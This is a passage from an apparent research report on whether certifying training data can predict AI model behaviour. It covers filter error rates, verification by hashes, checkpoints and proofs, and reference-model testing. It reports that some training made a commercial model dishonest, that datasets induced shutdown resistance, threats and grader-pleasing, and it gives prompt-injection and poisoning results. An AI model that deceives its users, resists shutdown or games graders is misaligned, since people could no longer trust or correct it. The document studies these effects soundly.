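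The test documents also matter. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best one scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents with false alarms. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An accurate error rate on convenient examples could therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on the corpus.

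Nobody yet knows what error rate would be low enough for the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found in smaller models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. If they do, the 400 documents the better filter missed might be harmless in a model with 2 billion parameters but enough to teach the skill to one with 2 trillion.

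Developers seldom publish the figures a certifier would need. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information among the things the developer removed, and says that detection tailored to individual harms is left for future models. Its section on pretraining filters gives no error rates, so an auditor could confirm everything in that section without learning how much the filters missed.

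## Ordinary-looking training data with effects reviewers did not expect

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, one of its commercial models, partly on business skills and on standing up to hostile AI agents. It later discovered that this had contributed to dishonesty, and left that training out of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. The dishonesty was a training side effect, meaning a change in a model's behaviour outside the subject of the training data. A filter like those that removed hazardous biology would not have helped, because it removes text on known dangerous subjects, and this data was about ordinary commerce.

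### What Anthropic removed from Claude

Anthropic published the account on 28 May in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the tests it ran before release. Anthropic gives no date for the discovery. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) places it after the release of Opus 4.7, so customers were probably already using that model.

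The training aimed to make the model bargain well and recognise scams. A company would want both from an AI agent that buys its inventory, so a reviewer who read the plans would have had little reason to object. Anthropic briefly reports the effect without explaining it. One possible explanation is that bluffing helps in a negotiation, and a model that learns to bluff suppliers may start to mislead the people it works for.

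Anthropic cites the component as an example of a training environment, which usually means a simulated task in which the model acts and receives a score. If the component was such a task, the negotiations did not exist until training began, so no certifier could have read them beforehand.

Removing the training made the model less profitable in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at its maximum effort setting and $7,971 at the high setting. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and $5,787 at the same settings. Anthropic attributes the drop to the newer model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The two models differ in other ways too, and Opus 4.8 earned less when it made more effort, so these balances are a rough measure of how much the training helped. But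 Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct it had seen from other recent models.

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to some prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. When both models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, single attempts in coding tests succeeded 7.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.3 per cent against Opus 4.7. When the models operated a computer's graphical interface, the rates were 7.1 and 0.5 per cent.

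The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the removal of the training is the likely reason. That is a reasonable inference, since the training was partly about hostile agents, but the web browsing results don't fit it. In those, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 40 per cent against Opus 4.7. However, the comparison favours the newer model because the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

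Anthropic says its added safeguards close the gap in practice. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critical review, objects that the card doesn't adequately address the decline in computer use. The figures support the objection. With safeguards on, single attempts still succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6 per cent against Opus 4.7, although the test had only 14 cases.

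This training seems to have made the model less honest but also harder to cheat, so a certifier that told developers to remove it would be making a product decision for them.

Anthropic looks for side effects by studying what its models do. While training Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour, had another model summarise them, and gave the summaries to researchers. In roughly one episode in 1,000, the model tried to work out what would please a grader, and its ideas strayed from what the task was meant to achieve.

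### Why harmless-looking data can change unrelated behaviour

The best-known research example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. The model became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reports that small changes to training data in this line of work led models to suggest stealing cargo from ships and to put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

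A control experiment by Betley and colleagues is more important for certification. They made a second dataset in which the user asked for insecure code in order to teach security, and the misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment and Emergent Alignment*, an essay on the finding, attributes the difference to the intent the answers imply. An assistant that supplies insecure code for a lesson doesn't appear malicious, but one that secretly adds it to a user's program does, and a model trained to imitate that behavior may become more malicious in general.

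Software that scans code for security holes would rate both datasets equally insecure, even though only one damaged the model. A reviewer who read the requests as well as the code could at least notice the difference. The same reasoning may explain why Claude's conduct improved so much more when Kutasov and colleagues trained it on transcripts where the assistant explained its values.

A careful certifier might reject the insecure-code dataset because its faults are visible, but other datasets with unexpected effects have no such faults. In later work, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century. A certifier checking that data for harmful content would have been correct to pass it.

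#### Traits that pass between related models

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that may mean nothing to a reader. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, the student, became fonder of owls after fine-tuning on the lists. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

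The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Such models have similar parameters, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's output shifts its own parameters in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. A student from a different base model can learn the same lists without picking up the preference.

A file of numbers could therefore be harmless to one developer and harmful to another, and inspecting the file would not show which developer it would harm. A certifier can still record which model generated the data and compare it with the model that will be trained on it. Fairly Trained already asks about the models used to generate synthetic data, for copyright reasons, and the same information would be useful here.

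### Asking researchers to predict the effect

Ye and colleagues tested whether experts can foresee side effects by reading the data. They assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a small language model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. These included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, treating drink-driving as normal and becoming distressed when criticised. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training examples.

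One such dataset includes cheerful cooking tips and an explanation for a parent of why we carry the one in addition. A model fine-tuned on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home, then advised them not to drive for 24 hours.

For the human study, Ye and colleagues chose 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour, and recruited 25 machine-learning researchers. Each researcher judged nine datasets, one of which openly displayed a behaviour and served as an attention check. Four failed this check. The other 21, most of them doctoral students, made 168 predictions about their other eight datasets.

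The researchers first saw ten of a dataset's roughly 150 examples and could open the rest. After at least 45 seconds, they saw the list of eight behaviours, chose the one they thought the data would produce, and stated how confident they were. Later they learned the answers, rated how surprising each was, and compared pairs of datasets to say which looked more like real training data.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that most of the datasets induced several of the eight behaviours. They therefore counted an answer as correct if it named any behaviour the data induced, which raised the score for random guessing to 50 per cent. They also reported results under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset had been selected for.

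| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the data induced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the dataset was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did slightly better than chance under both rules. They were right more often when they felt more confident, but they described most of their answers as educated guesses. A certifier who refused to approve a dataset based on an educated guess would have approved very few of these.

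Reviewers did worst on the datasets that looked most natural. They scored 7 points above chance on the third that an AI judge had rated most natural, and 22 points above chance on the third it had rated least natural. The reviewers' own judgments of what looked natural agreed with the AI judge's in 54 per cent of comparisons and contradicted them in 23 per cent. In the rest, the reviewers saw no difference.

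A professional certifier would probably take more care than the researchers in the study, who spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples only 35 per cent of the time. The study can't show how much better they would have done with a day per dataset.

#### How the AI model scored 86 per cent

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered three times for each dataset, and 86 per cent of its answers were right. Part of that score came from repeating one answer. In 82 cases it failed to name the behaviour a dataset had been selected for, and in 64 of those it said the data would make a model resist being shut down. Resistance to shutdown was so common that 44 of these 64 answers counted as correct.

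Of the 64 datasets, 43 induced the effect. Someone who predicted it every time without reading any of the data would have scored at least 67 per cent, more than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning simply made the model more willing to engage with questions about its own shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. If so, a prediction can be correct without showing any understanding of the dataset.

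The stricter rule gives less credit for this, but GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 57 per cent, compared with the researchers' 21 per cent. It evidently picked up something in the data that they missed. But bigger models were not always better at the task.

### How far these results apply

Ye and colleagues set out to collect datasets with surprising effects and chose the 64 to range from easy to hard, so their study can't show how common such datasets are. If one commercial dataset in ten thousand has a serious hidden effect, a certifier can mostly ignore the problem, but if one in twenty does, a certificate based on reading gives much less assurance. To measure the rate, someone would have to train models on a random sample of the datasets developers use and test those models.

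The effects were also often modest. The cooking dataset raised the model's average score for encouraging drink-driving from about 0.10 to 0.22, where 1 would mean that every test answer clearly encouraged it. Some effects didn't recur when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on 540 datasets from an expanded collection. Only 75 per cent of these datasets raised the intended behaviour above its original level by the required margin, and 66 per cent passed a stricter test.

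They introduced the stricter test because they had found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone could push some behaviours past the original threshold. The human study used the original threshold, so some of the effects the researchers failed to predict may have come from fine-tuning in general, in which case reading the data would not have revealed their cause.

Each dataset had only about 150 examples, and the model received no other fine-tuning. A developer would normally mix such a set into a much larger one, like the 200,000 conversations in the opening example, but this may not dilute a side effect. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that datasets can interact, so a mixture may affect a model in ways that its parts do not. A developer that combines two certified datasets therefore can't assume that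 the certificates apply to the combination.

The study's task was easier than a certifier's in one respect, because the researchers knew that every dataset had one of eight effects. A certifier has no such list, and most of the data it reads may be harmless. Ye and colleagues included no harmless datasets, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would reject good data by mistake. They had tried letting their AI reviewers answer that none of the behaviours applied, but dropped that option because the reviewers chose it too often.

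An AI reviewer also tried to predict side effects without any list, with up to four guesses per dataset. Across the whole collection, its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of datasets and partly matched it for 37 per cent. For the other 44 per cent, the match was weak at best.

### Forecasting behaviour from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied a question closer to the certifier's. They gave AI forecasters a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset of 1,000 examples and a specific failing, such as flattery or deception. The forecasters estimated the probability that training on the data would make the failing significantly more common. The researchers then compared these forecasts with the results of training the models.

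Some of the datasets contained one narrow kind of bad advice, some were harmless, and some were real training conversations that Chen and colleagues had mixed with bad examples. To make the test realistic, they used only unfamiliar datasets and the five most capable of their 17 models. The failing became more common in about 22 per cent of the test cases.

Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for a forecast. On a version of the test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol easily beat the researchers in the other study. The most likely explanation is that choosing the best of eight options, when one of them must be right, is much easier than deciding whether anything will go wrong, which is what certifiers have to do.

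Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting up the work. One AI agent searches the dataset for patterns that might corrupt a model and writes a report. A second agent uses the report to rate how strongly and how broadly the data push a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often each kind of misbehaviour has emerged in past training and how prone the model already is to it. This forecaster was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the balanced test.

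Suppose a certifier uses the forecaster on 1,000 pairs of a dataset and a possible failing, and training would produce the failing in 220 of them. If the forecaster is right 70 per cent of the time on both good and bad cases, it flags 154 of the 220, along with 234 harmless ones. It clears the other 612, but 66 of those go wrong after training. The risk is therefore about 11 per cent for a cleared pair, compared with 22 per cent overall. That would help a developer decide what to test first, but buyers would soon stop trusting a certificate that was wrong one time in nine.

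The forecaster doesn't remove the need to train models, either. Chen and colleagues fitted its formula to the results of fine-tuning twelve weaker models, and somebody has to do that training before anyone can forecast from reading alone. They also tested only fine-tuning on written examples. Opus 4.7 probably learned its business skills by acting in simulated tasks, and the forecaster has never been tested on that kind of training.

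#### Data that pass a safety screen

Chen and colleagues also tried to use the forecasts to clean a set of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training set. All of the conversations had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data, but training on them still made models choose misaligned answers more often in multiple-choice tests. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

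Removing the conversations the forecasting system picked out reduced the harm in all four models tested, although an ordinary AI classifier did equally well on one of them. But deleting the same number of conversations at random had mixed results, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data.

A more realistic test was inconclusive. An AI investigator held long conversations with versions of GPT-4.1 and scored their misconduct. Training on the unfiltered conversations raised the score by 0.13 and training on the filtered ones raised it by 0.09, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If a certifier approved the filtered data because of the multiple-choice results, a model trained on it might give better test answers without behaving any better with users.

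### What a certifier can learn from reading alone

PIP's auditors could have caught the company by checking its purchase records, which contradicted its story. But when training has an unexpected side effect, an auditor can find nothing wrong with the data even after reading every example, as was possible with the cooking dataset. More careful auditing would make certificates more accurate about what the data contain, but not necessarily about what the model will do.

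Repeating the audit wouldn't solve this either. In Gujarat, a second team could expose a false pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. But two honest reviewers of an ordinary-looking dataset would probably agree that it was harmless. To check their conclusion, someone would have to train a model on the data and test how it behaves.

A certifier that only reads the data can still make narrower claims. It can state that it searched for instructions for making weapons and how much the search was likely to miss, and the filtering experiments suggest that this kind of claim can predict what a model knows. It can also report security holes in code and whether users asked for them. But it can't conclude from finding no harmful content that the data won't make a model behave badly.

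Some evidence supports certifying data, because these side effects seem to depend largely on the data, unlike those of subliminal learning, so a test on one model can be informative about others. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or failing. Ye and colleagues tried their datasets on five other models, including some from a different family, and 72 per cent had the intended effect on all five. That share fell to 53 per cent among datasets whose effect all three AI reviewers had missed.

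A developer that holds a certificate may also be tempted to test its own model less. Anthropic discovered the problem with Opus 4.7 because it investigated how its training affected the model. If it had relied instead on a certifier's finding that the business material was lawful, accurate and free of harmful content, it might have given Opus 4.8 the same training, even if that finding was correct.

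## How to design a data certificate that predicts model behaviour

Anthropic discovered Claude's dishonesty by testing a model it had already trained. A certifier could run a similar test earlier and on a smaller scale, by training a model on the data before the developer trains the real one. The result predicts behaviour only if the developer trains on the same data, and it improves behaviour only if the developer acts on it. Each of the four conditions therefore needs its own method. Some methods cost little and are ready to use, while others work only on small models or exist only as plans.

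### Measuring what the data contain

A certifier should choose a property that software can check the same way every time, and state how often the data violate it. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such certificates for code datasets. The 18 researchers and engineers interviewed for the paper described spending time on a dataset, finding faults and quietly abandoning it, so the next team had to find the same faults again. Written descriptions help little. Only one of five popular code datasets documented whether its programs build (can be turned into working software).

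Under the proposal, a sponsor pays for the audit and submits an exact version of the dataset, the properties to check, the version of the checking software, and a tolerance for each property, such as at most 0.5 per cent of programs failing to build. A public record then fixes a random seed, which sets the order in which people check the items, so the sponsor can't steer them towards the best ones. Users of the dataset run the checks and publish the results. Arbiters repeat the checks and update a "confidence card", which gives the number of items checked, the number of violations and a range for the true violation rate. The dataset is "clean" if the top of that range is within the tolerance for every property, "dirty" if the bottom of the range reaches the tolerance for any property, and "pending" otherwise.

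The range comes from a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only if the certifier chose the sample size in advance. If the certifier checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it is good enough, it has many chances to benefit from a lucky run, and it will pass bad datasets more often than the 95 per cent level implies. A confidence sequence uses wider intervals so that the guarantee covers every sample size at once, and the certifier can stop at any point.

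After t items with an observed violation rate p, the method rules out any true rate u for which

t × d(p, u) ≥ ln(2 log₂(2t) / δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, usually 0.05, and d(p, u) = p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u)) measures how poorly the rate u fits the results. As t grows, the left side grows in proportion and the right side barely grows, so the range narrows. To certify a violation rate below 0.5 per cent, a certifier that finds no faults has to check about 1,220 items. If the sample size were fixed in advance, about 600 would be enough.

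Mbodji and colleagues' example shows why someone should recalculate these cards. For 7 violations in 2,500 items, they give the range as 0.13 to 0.48 per cent and label the dataset clean. Their formula gives about 0.05 to 0.83 per cent, which makes the dataset pending. If violations kept appearing at the same rate, the certifier would have to check about 11,000 items before the top of the range fell below 0.5 per cent. The mistake affects only the illustration, but nobody has yet tested the method in practice. Mbodji and colleagues list pilot projects among their future plans.

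The range also covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the checking software. If the software recognises 60 per cent of bad items, a measured limit of 0.5 per cent means a true limit of about 0.83 per cent, so the card should also state the software's miss rate on real documents. For rare and dangerous text, the certifier still has to run the software on the whole dataset instead of a sample.

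#### Grading the paperwork

Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri (2025), in *Compliance Rating Scheme*, take a different approach, grading image, video and audio datasets from A to G. A dataset starts at G and rises one grade for each of six criteria it meets:

- Its makers explain how they collected and processed it in enough detail for someone to reproduce it.
- It respects the licence of every item.
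- It flags items whose licence is unclear.
- It lets creators have their work removed.
- It keeps a log of changes.
- It records the source and retention period in each item's metadata.

The scheme's creators graded four datasets. A collection of 39,070 bird photographs got a C, partly because it had no log of changes. MS COCO, a set of more than 300,000 Flickr photos, got an F. These grades help a photographer who wants to know whether developers respect licences. But videos of actors giving dangerous medical advice could earn an A if the actors consented and the makers kept good records. The scheme also weights all criteria equally, so recording a retention period counts as much as respecting licences.

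A developer choosing data for a chatbot would learn more from a confidence card, as long as the property on the card affects how the chatbot behaves.

### Fingerprinting the dataset

A certifier can tie a certificate to particular data using the kind of fingerprint that Henry proposed to the European Commission. This fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file of any length by a cryptographic hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. A Merkle root extends this to many files by hashing their hashes. The table uses invented two-character codes for a dataset of four files, but real codes are usually 64 characters long.

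| Step | What goes in | Code that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash each file | A, B, C, D | 3f, 91, c8, 07 |
| Hash the first pair of codes | 3f and 91 | a2 |
| Hash the second pair of codes | c8 and 07 | 5e |
| Hash the two results | a2 and 5e | d4 (the root) |

If someone edits a single conversation in file B, the file's code changes from 91, which changes a2 and therefore the root. The certifier signs the root d4 with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Henry says this check would take a regulator less than a second and wouldn't require access to the data.

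The structure also lets someone prove that a file belongs to the dataset without showing the others. The owner of file C hands over C and the codes 07 and a2. A checker hashes C to get c8, combines c8 with 07 to get 5e, and combines a2 with 5e to get d4. For a million files, the checker would need only about 20 codes.

The root proves that the files haven't changed, but not what the developer trained on. A developer can train on A, B, C, D and an uncertified file E, or on E alone, and the signed root will still be d4.

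*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by signing hashes of the data, the training code and the finished model's parameters, and linking them in one record. Anyone can then detect a later change to any of the three. But the link between the data and the parameters is still the signer's claim, and the paper says that "trusted" does not mean secure. It also warns that signing very large datasets is difficult and suggests signing a sample of blocks, which would leave changes to the other blocks undetected.

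### Checking what the developer trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of proving that a model was trained on particular data, and proposes a partial solution. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and gives them to the certifier with the data and code. The certifier can then test the developer's account of when the model trained on which data, because a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer says the model trained on certain documents between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the advantage on those documents should be largest at the sixth.

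A dishonest developer might try to invent a harmless dataset that fits the checkpoints it already has. To prevent this, the protocol uses the dataset's hashes to generate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training documents. Changing one character of the dataset would change the whole order, so the checkpoints would no longer match.

In an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, these tests used 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training run. They worked well for detecting data that the developer claimed to have used but hadn't. They can't detect undeclared data, because the certifier doesn't know which documents to test. To find such data, the certifier has to repeat part of the training and compare the resulting parameters with the developer's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would go undetected, so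 the method can't find deliberately planted hidden behaviours. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because those data don't exist before training.

The certifier also needs to check the model that training started from. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on privately scraped data first and approved data afterwards. A certificate for fine-tuning data should therefore include a hash of the pretrained model, and the certifier should repeat the fine-tuning from that model.

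#### Recording the run as it happens

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that keeps records during training. Each time the model updates its parameters, software records a hash of the batch of data and compact fingerprints of the parameters before and after. It signs the records in a chain, so nobody can remove or replace one unnoticed, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that the declared data produce the recorded result. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to poison a model. Training with the system took at most 19 per cent longer.

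Checking 1 per cent of updates works better for a long training run than for a short one. If a developer uses undeclared data in 300 updates, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Fine-tuning on the 200,000 conversations from the opening example, 64 at a time, takes only 3,125 updates. Ten of those could include 640 undeclared conversations, and a 1 per cent check would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time. For a run this short, the certifier should repeat every update, which takes about as much computation as the fine-tuning did.

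The practical version of the system also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, one of the intended uses, but a company with a lot of money at stake could put far more effort into breaking the program.

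A zero-knowledge proof avoids that assumption. It lets a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation on data it had committed to, without revealing the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to the data before training, so it can't choose a convenient dataset later. The obstacle is the time these proofs take. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 3,000 steps would take four to nine days to prove on one processor. A bank might accept that delay for a model it updates once a year. Xia and colleagues note that secure areas built into processors are much faster, but the certifier then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

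#### Testing the finished model for traces of its data

A certifier without access to the training run can look for signs of a dataset in the finished model. One common test compares how well the model predicts the suspected documents with how well it predicts similar documents it has never seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods in 335 evaluations, mostly on openly available models, and got the right answer in 201, or 60 per cent. The comparison test raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or subject, because the model may predict one set better even if it wasn't trained on it. The researchers conclude that these tests can't yet replace open records of the data.

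An owner can make a dataset easier to trace by marking it before release. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a watermark that someone can detect from a model's answers alone. If a certified dataset carried one, a buyer could confirm that the developer had trained on that dataset, though the developer might also have used other data.

Failing to find traces of a dataset doesn't prove that the developer left it out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof of non-use as unsolved, but *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Documents tend to fall in a similar order of difficulty for two models that haven't seen them, and training one of the models on them disturbs that order. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the agreement between two models' rankings fell from 0.84, where 1 means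 identical, to 0.25 after one model trained on the articles. A test based on this change correctly ruled out every unused dataset the team tried, with as few as 100 documents. A newspaper could use it to check a developer's promise to exclude its archive, but showing that a model was trained only on certified data would require running the test on all other data.

A certifier can currently verify a short fine-tuning run if the developer hands over the data, code and starting model. It still has to trust much of what the developer says about pretraining the largest models.

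### Training a reference model

To find out how a dataset affects a model's behaviour, the certifier can fine-tune one copy of the model on it and another on the same amount of ordinary data, then give both the same tests. It should repeat this several times with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading training data can miss large effects on a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on data that people and language models had screened to remove any apparent connection to Ronald Reagan. A keyword search and an AI reviewer both predicted that the data would have no effect. When asked about a favourite leader, the model named Reagan in 9.4 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 98.4 per cent afterwards.

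The same experiments show why the second copy is necessary. When the team trained the model on data meant to make it prefer New York City, the share of answers naming the city fell from 75.8 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Training on ordinary data reduced the share even further, to 0.8 per cent, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. In another test, secure code made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than insecure code did. Without the second copy, a certifier could easily blame a dataset for changes that almost any dataset would cause.

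Wang and colleagues timed four fine-tuning runs, which took between 28 and 123 minutes each on one processor. Their datasets were small, with 8,747 examples in the Reagan set. At the same speed, three pairs of runs on 200,000 conversations would take a few hundred hours at most. One person reading those conversations at a minute each would need more than 3,300 hours.

The team also tried to predict the effect without training. They averaged the model's internal response to the data and added that average to an untrained copy while it answered questions. This took about a quarter of the time or less. It correctly predicted that the model would favour Reagan more, but put the figure at 22 per cent instead of 98. For New York, it predicted a rise to 83 per cent. The method could help a certifier decide which datasets to test first, but not what to write on a certificate.

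The certificate should state exactly what the certifier tested. An invented example for the 200,000 conversations might look like this:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 200,000 conversations with root d4 |
| Property | Less than 0.5% contain harmful advice, after allowing for a checker that misses 8% of it |
| Training | The certifier repeated the developer's whole fine-tuning run |
| Effect | 1.1% harmful answers to 2,000 unpublished questions, compared with 3.4% after training on ordinary conversations |
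| Valid for | One named base model, in English, for customer service, without web search |
| Ends | When the data or base model change, or after 12 months |

#### Larger models

The certifier may be able to afford tests only on a smaller model than the one the developer plans to sell. Most of Ye and colleagues' datasets affected other models in the same way, and filtering worked better as models grew, at least in the sizes tested, which gives some reason to expect the results to carry over. But a small model can pass a test simply because it isn't capable of the behaviour being tested. If it can't write working malicious software whatever data it was trained on, its result is no evidence of how a larger model that can write it will behave.

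A sensible rule would be to test three model sizes from the same family and extend the certificate to the next size up only if the effect is steady or changes predictably across them. Subliminal learning generally transmits traits only between models that share a base model, so a certifier shouldn't extend the result to a different family without new tests.

#### Mixtures of datasets

Datasets can interact, but ten datasets have 1,023 possible combinations, which is too many to test. A certifier could instead train one model on all ten datasets and ten more models that each leave out a different one.

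*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) used this design for models that sort text into categories. It compared a model trained on a whole group of datasets with others that each lacked one. The difference in learned word associations matched the missing dataset every time. These models were much simpler than chatbots, and the study measured word associations rather than behaviour, but the result suggests that one dataset's contribution can still be detected in a mixture.

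Leaving out one dataset at a time can still miss a problem. If two datasets each teach a model to flatter users, removing either one changes nothing, and both look harmless. The certifier should therefore first test the model trained on the full mixture, then use the models trained with one dataset left out only to trace any problems it finds. Wang and colleagues left mixtures of normal and biased data for later work.

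#### Behaviour nobody thought to test

If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test with 500 questions will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Asking more questions helps catch rare behaviour, but not behaviour that none of the questions would provoke. A certifier can reduce this risk by having an AI investigator hold long, open conversations with both reference models and look for any consistent difference, without working from a preset list of failings. The certifier should still list what the certificate covers and make no claim about the rest. A phrase like "No harmful effects found" would encourage the same misunderstanding that buyers had about TRUSTe's privacy seal.

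### Giving developers a reason to change

Grades alone may do little to change which datasets developers use. Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri expect developers to stop using badly rated datasets, but they base this on figures about online shoppers and star ratings. One of the AI practitioners who tried their software gave a low score when rating how likely they were to use it, because "my projects aren't really about ethics".

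The Gujarat reform suggests a better structure, with randomly assigned certifiers, flat fees paid from a common fund, and backchecks. In a backcheck of a data certificate, a second laboratory would repeat the whole case, drawing its own sample, training its own reference models and writing its own questions. Backchecking a random fifth of cases would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing.

Two honest laboratories won't get identical results, so the scheme's operators need to find out how much disagreement is normal. They could begin by having several laboratories certify the same dataset. If the laboratories report harmful-answer rates of 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, a certifier that reports 1.1 on a similar case is unremarkable, but one that reports 0.1 should have to explain the difference. The scheme's main weakness is that few developers would volunteer for it, because they couldn't choose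 their certifier. A government, insurer or large buyer would probably have to require it.

A certificate should also expire when the data change. The Merkle root makes this easy to enforce, because a new version of the dataset has a new root that the old certificate doesn't cover. A developer that fine-tunes every month would need twelve certificates a year, so the scheme should offer a shorter procedure in which the certifier checks only the additions but trains new reference models on the whole updated set. Pasfield (2025) argues in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* that a certification scheme should define in advance which updates trigger a new assessment. Otherwise, developers would decide for themselves which changes were minor.

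When a deployed model fails, the certifier can give the same requests to its two reference models. If only the model trained on the certified data fails, the data are probably responsible. If neither fails, the cause may be the developer's instructions to the model, a search tool or undeclared data. The certifier should withdraw the certificate whenever the model does much worse than predicted, without having to prove why, since buyers relied on the prediction. It also needs a public register of withdrawals. Safronov and colleagues leave the recall of signed records to future research, although the links in those records would help identify every model trained on a dataset that later proves faulty.

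Someone may also discover a new danger after the certifier has finished. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request the results of new calculations on the data and model. For example, a certifier could count the documents that mention a newly discovered trigger phrase. These proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

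### A trial of certification

These measures might still have no effect on the models people use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* says that its framework isn't designed to establish that good process causes good outcomes, and that doing so would take long studies across many fields. For data certificates, a randomised trial could test this more directly.

For the trial, the organisers would recruit companies that are about to fine-tune a model and randomly assign each project to immediate certification or a waiting list. After the companies finish training, a separate team would test every model without knowing which group it belonged to. The certifier must not see these tests beforehand, because it might steer developers towards passing them. The organisers would also decide in advance what counts as failure, for example harmful answers to more than 2 per cent of the questions.

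The number of projects depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. If 10 per cent of uncertified projects fail and certification halves that, they need about 435 projects in each group. The calculation uses two conventions. The trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one if certification does nothing. With n projects per group and failure rates of 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.075,

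n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

That would mean about 44 failures in one group and 22 in the other. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a fall from 10 to 8 per cent, would require a much larger trial, with about 3,200 projects per group.

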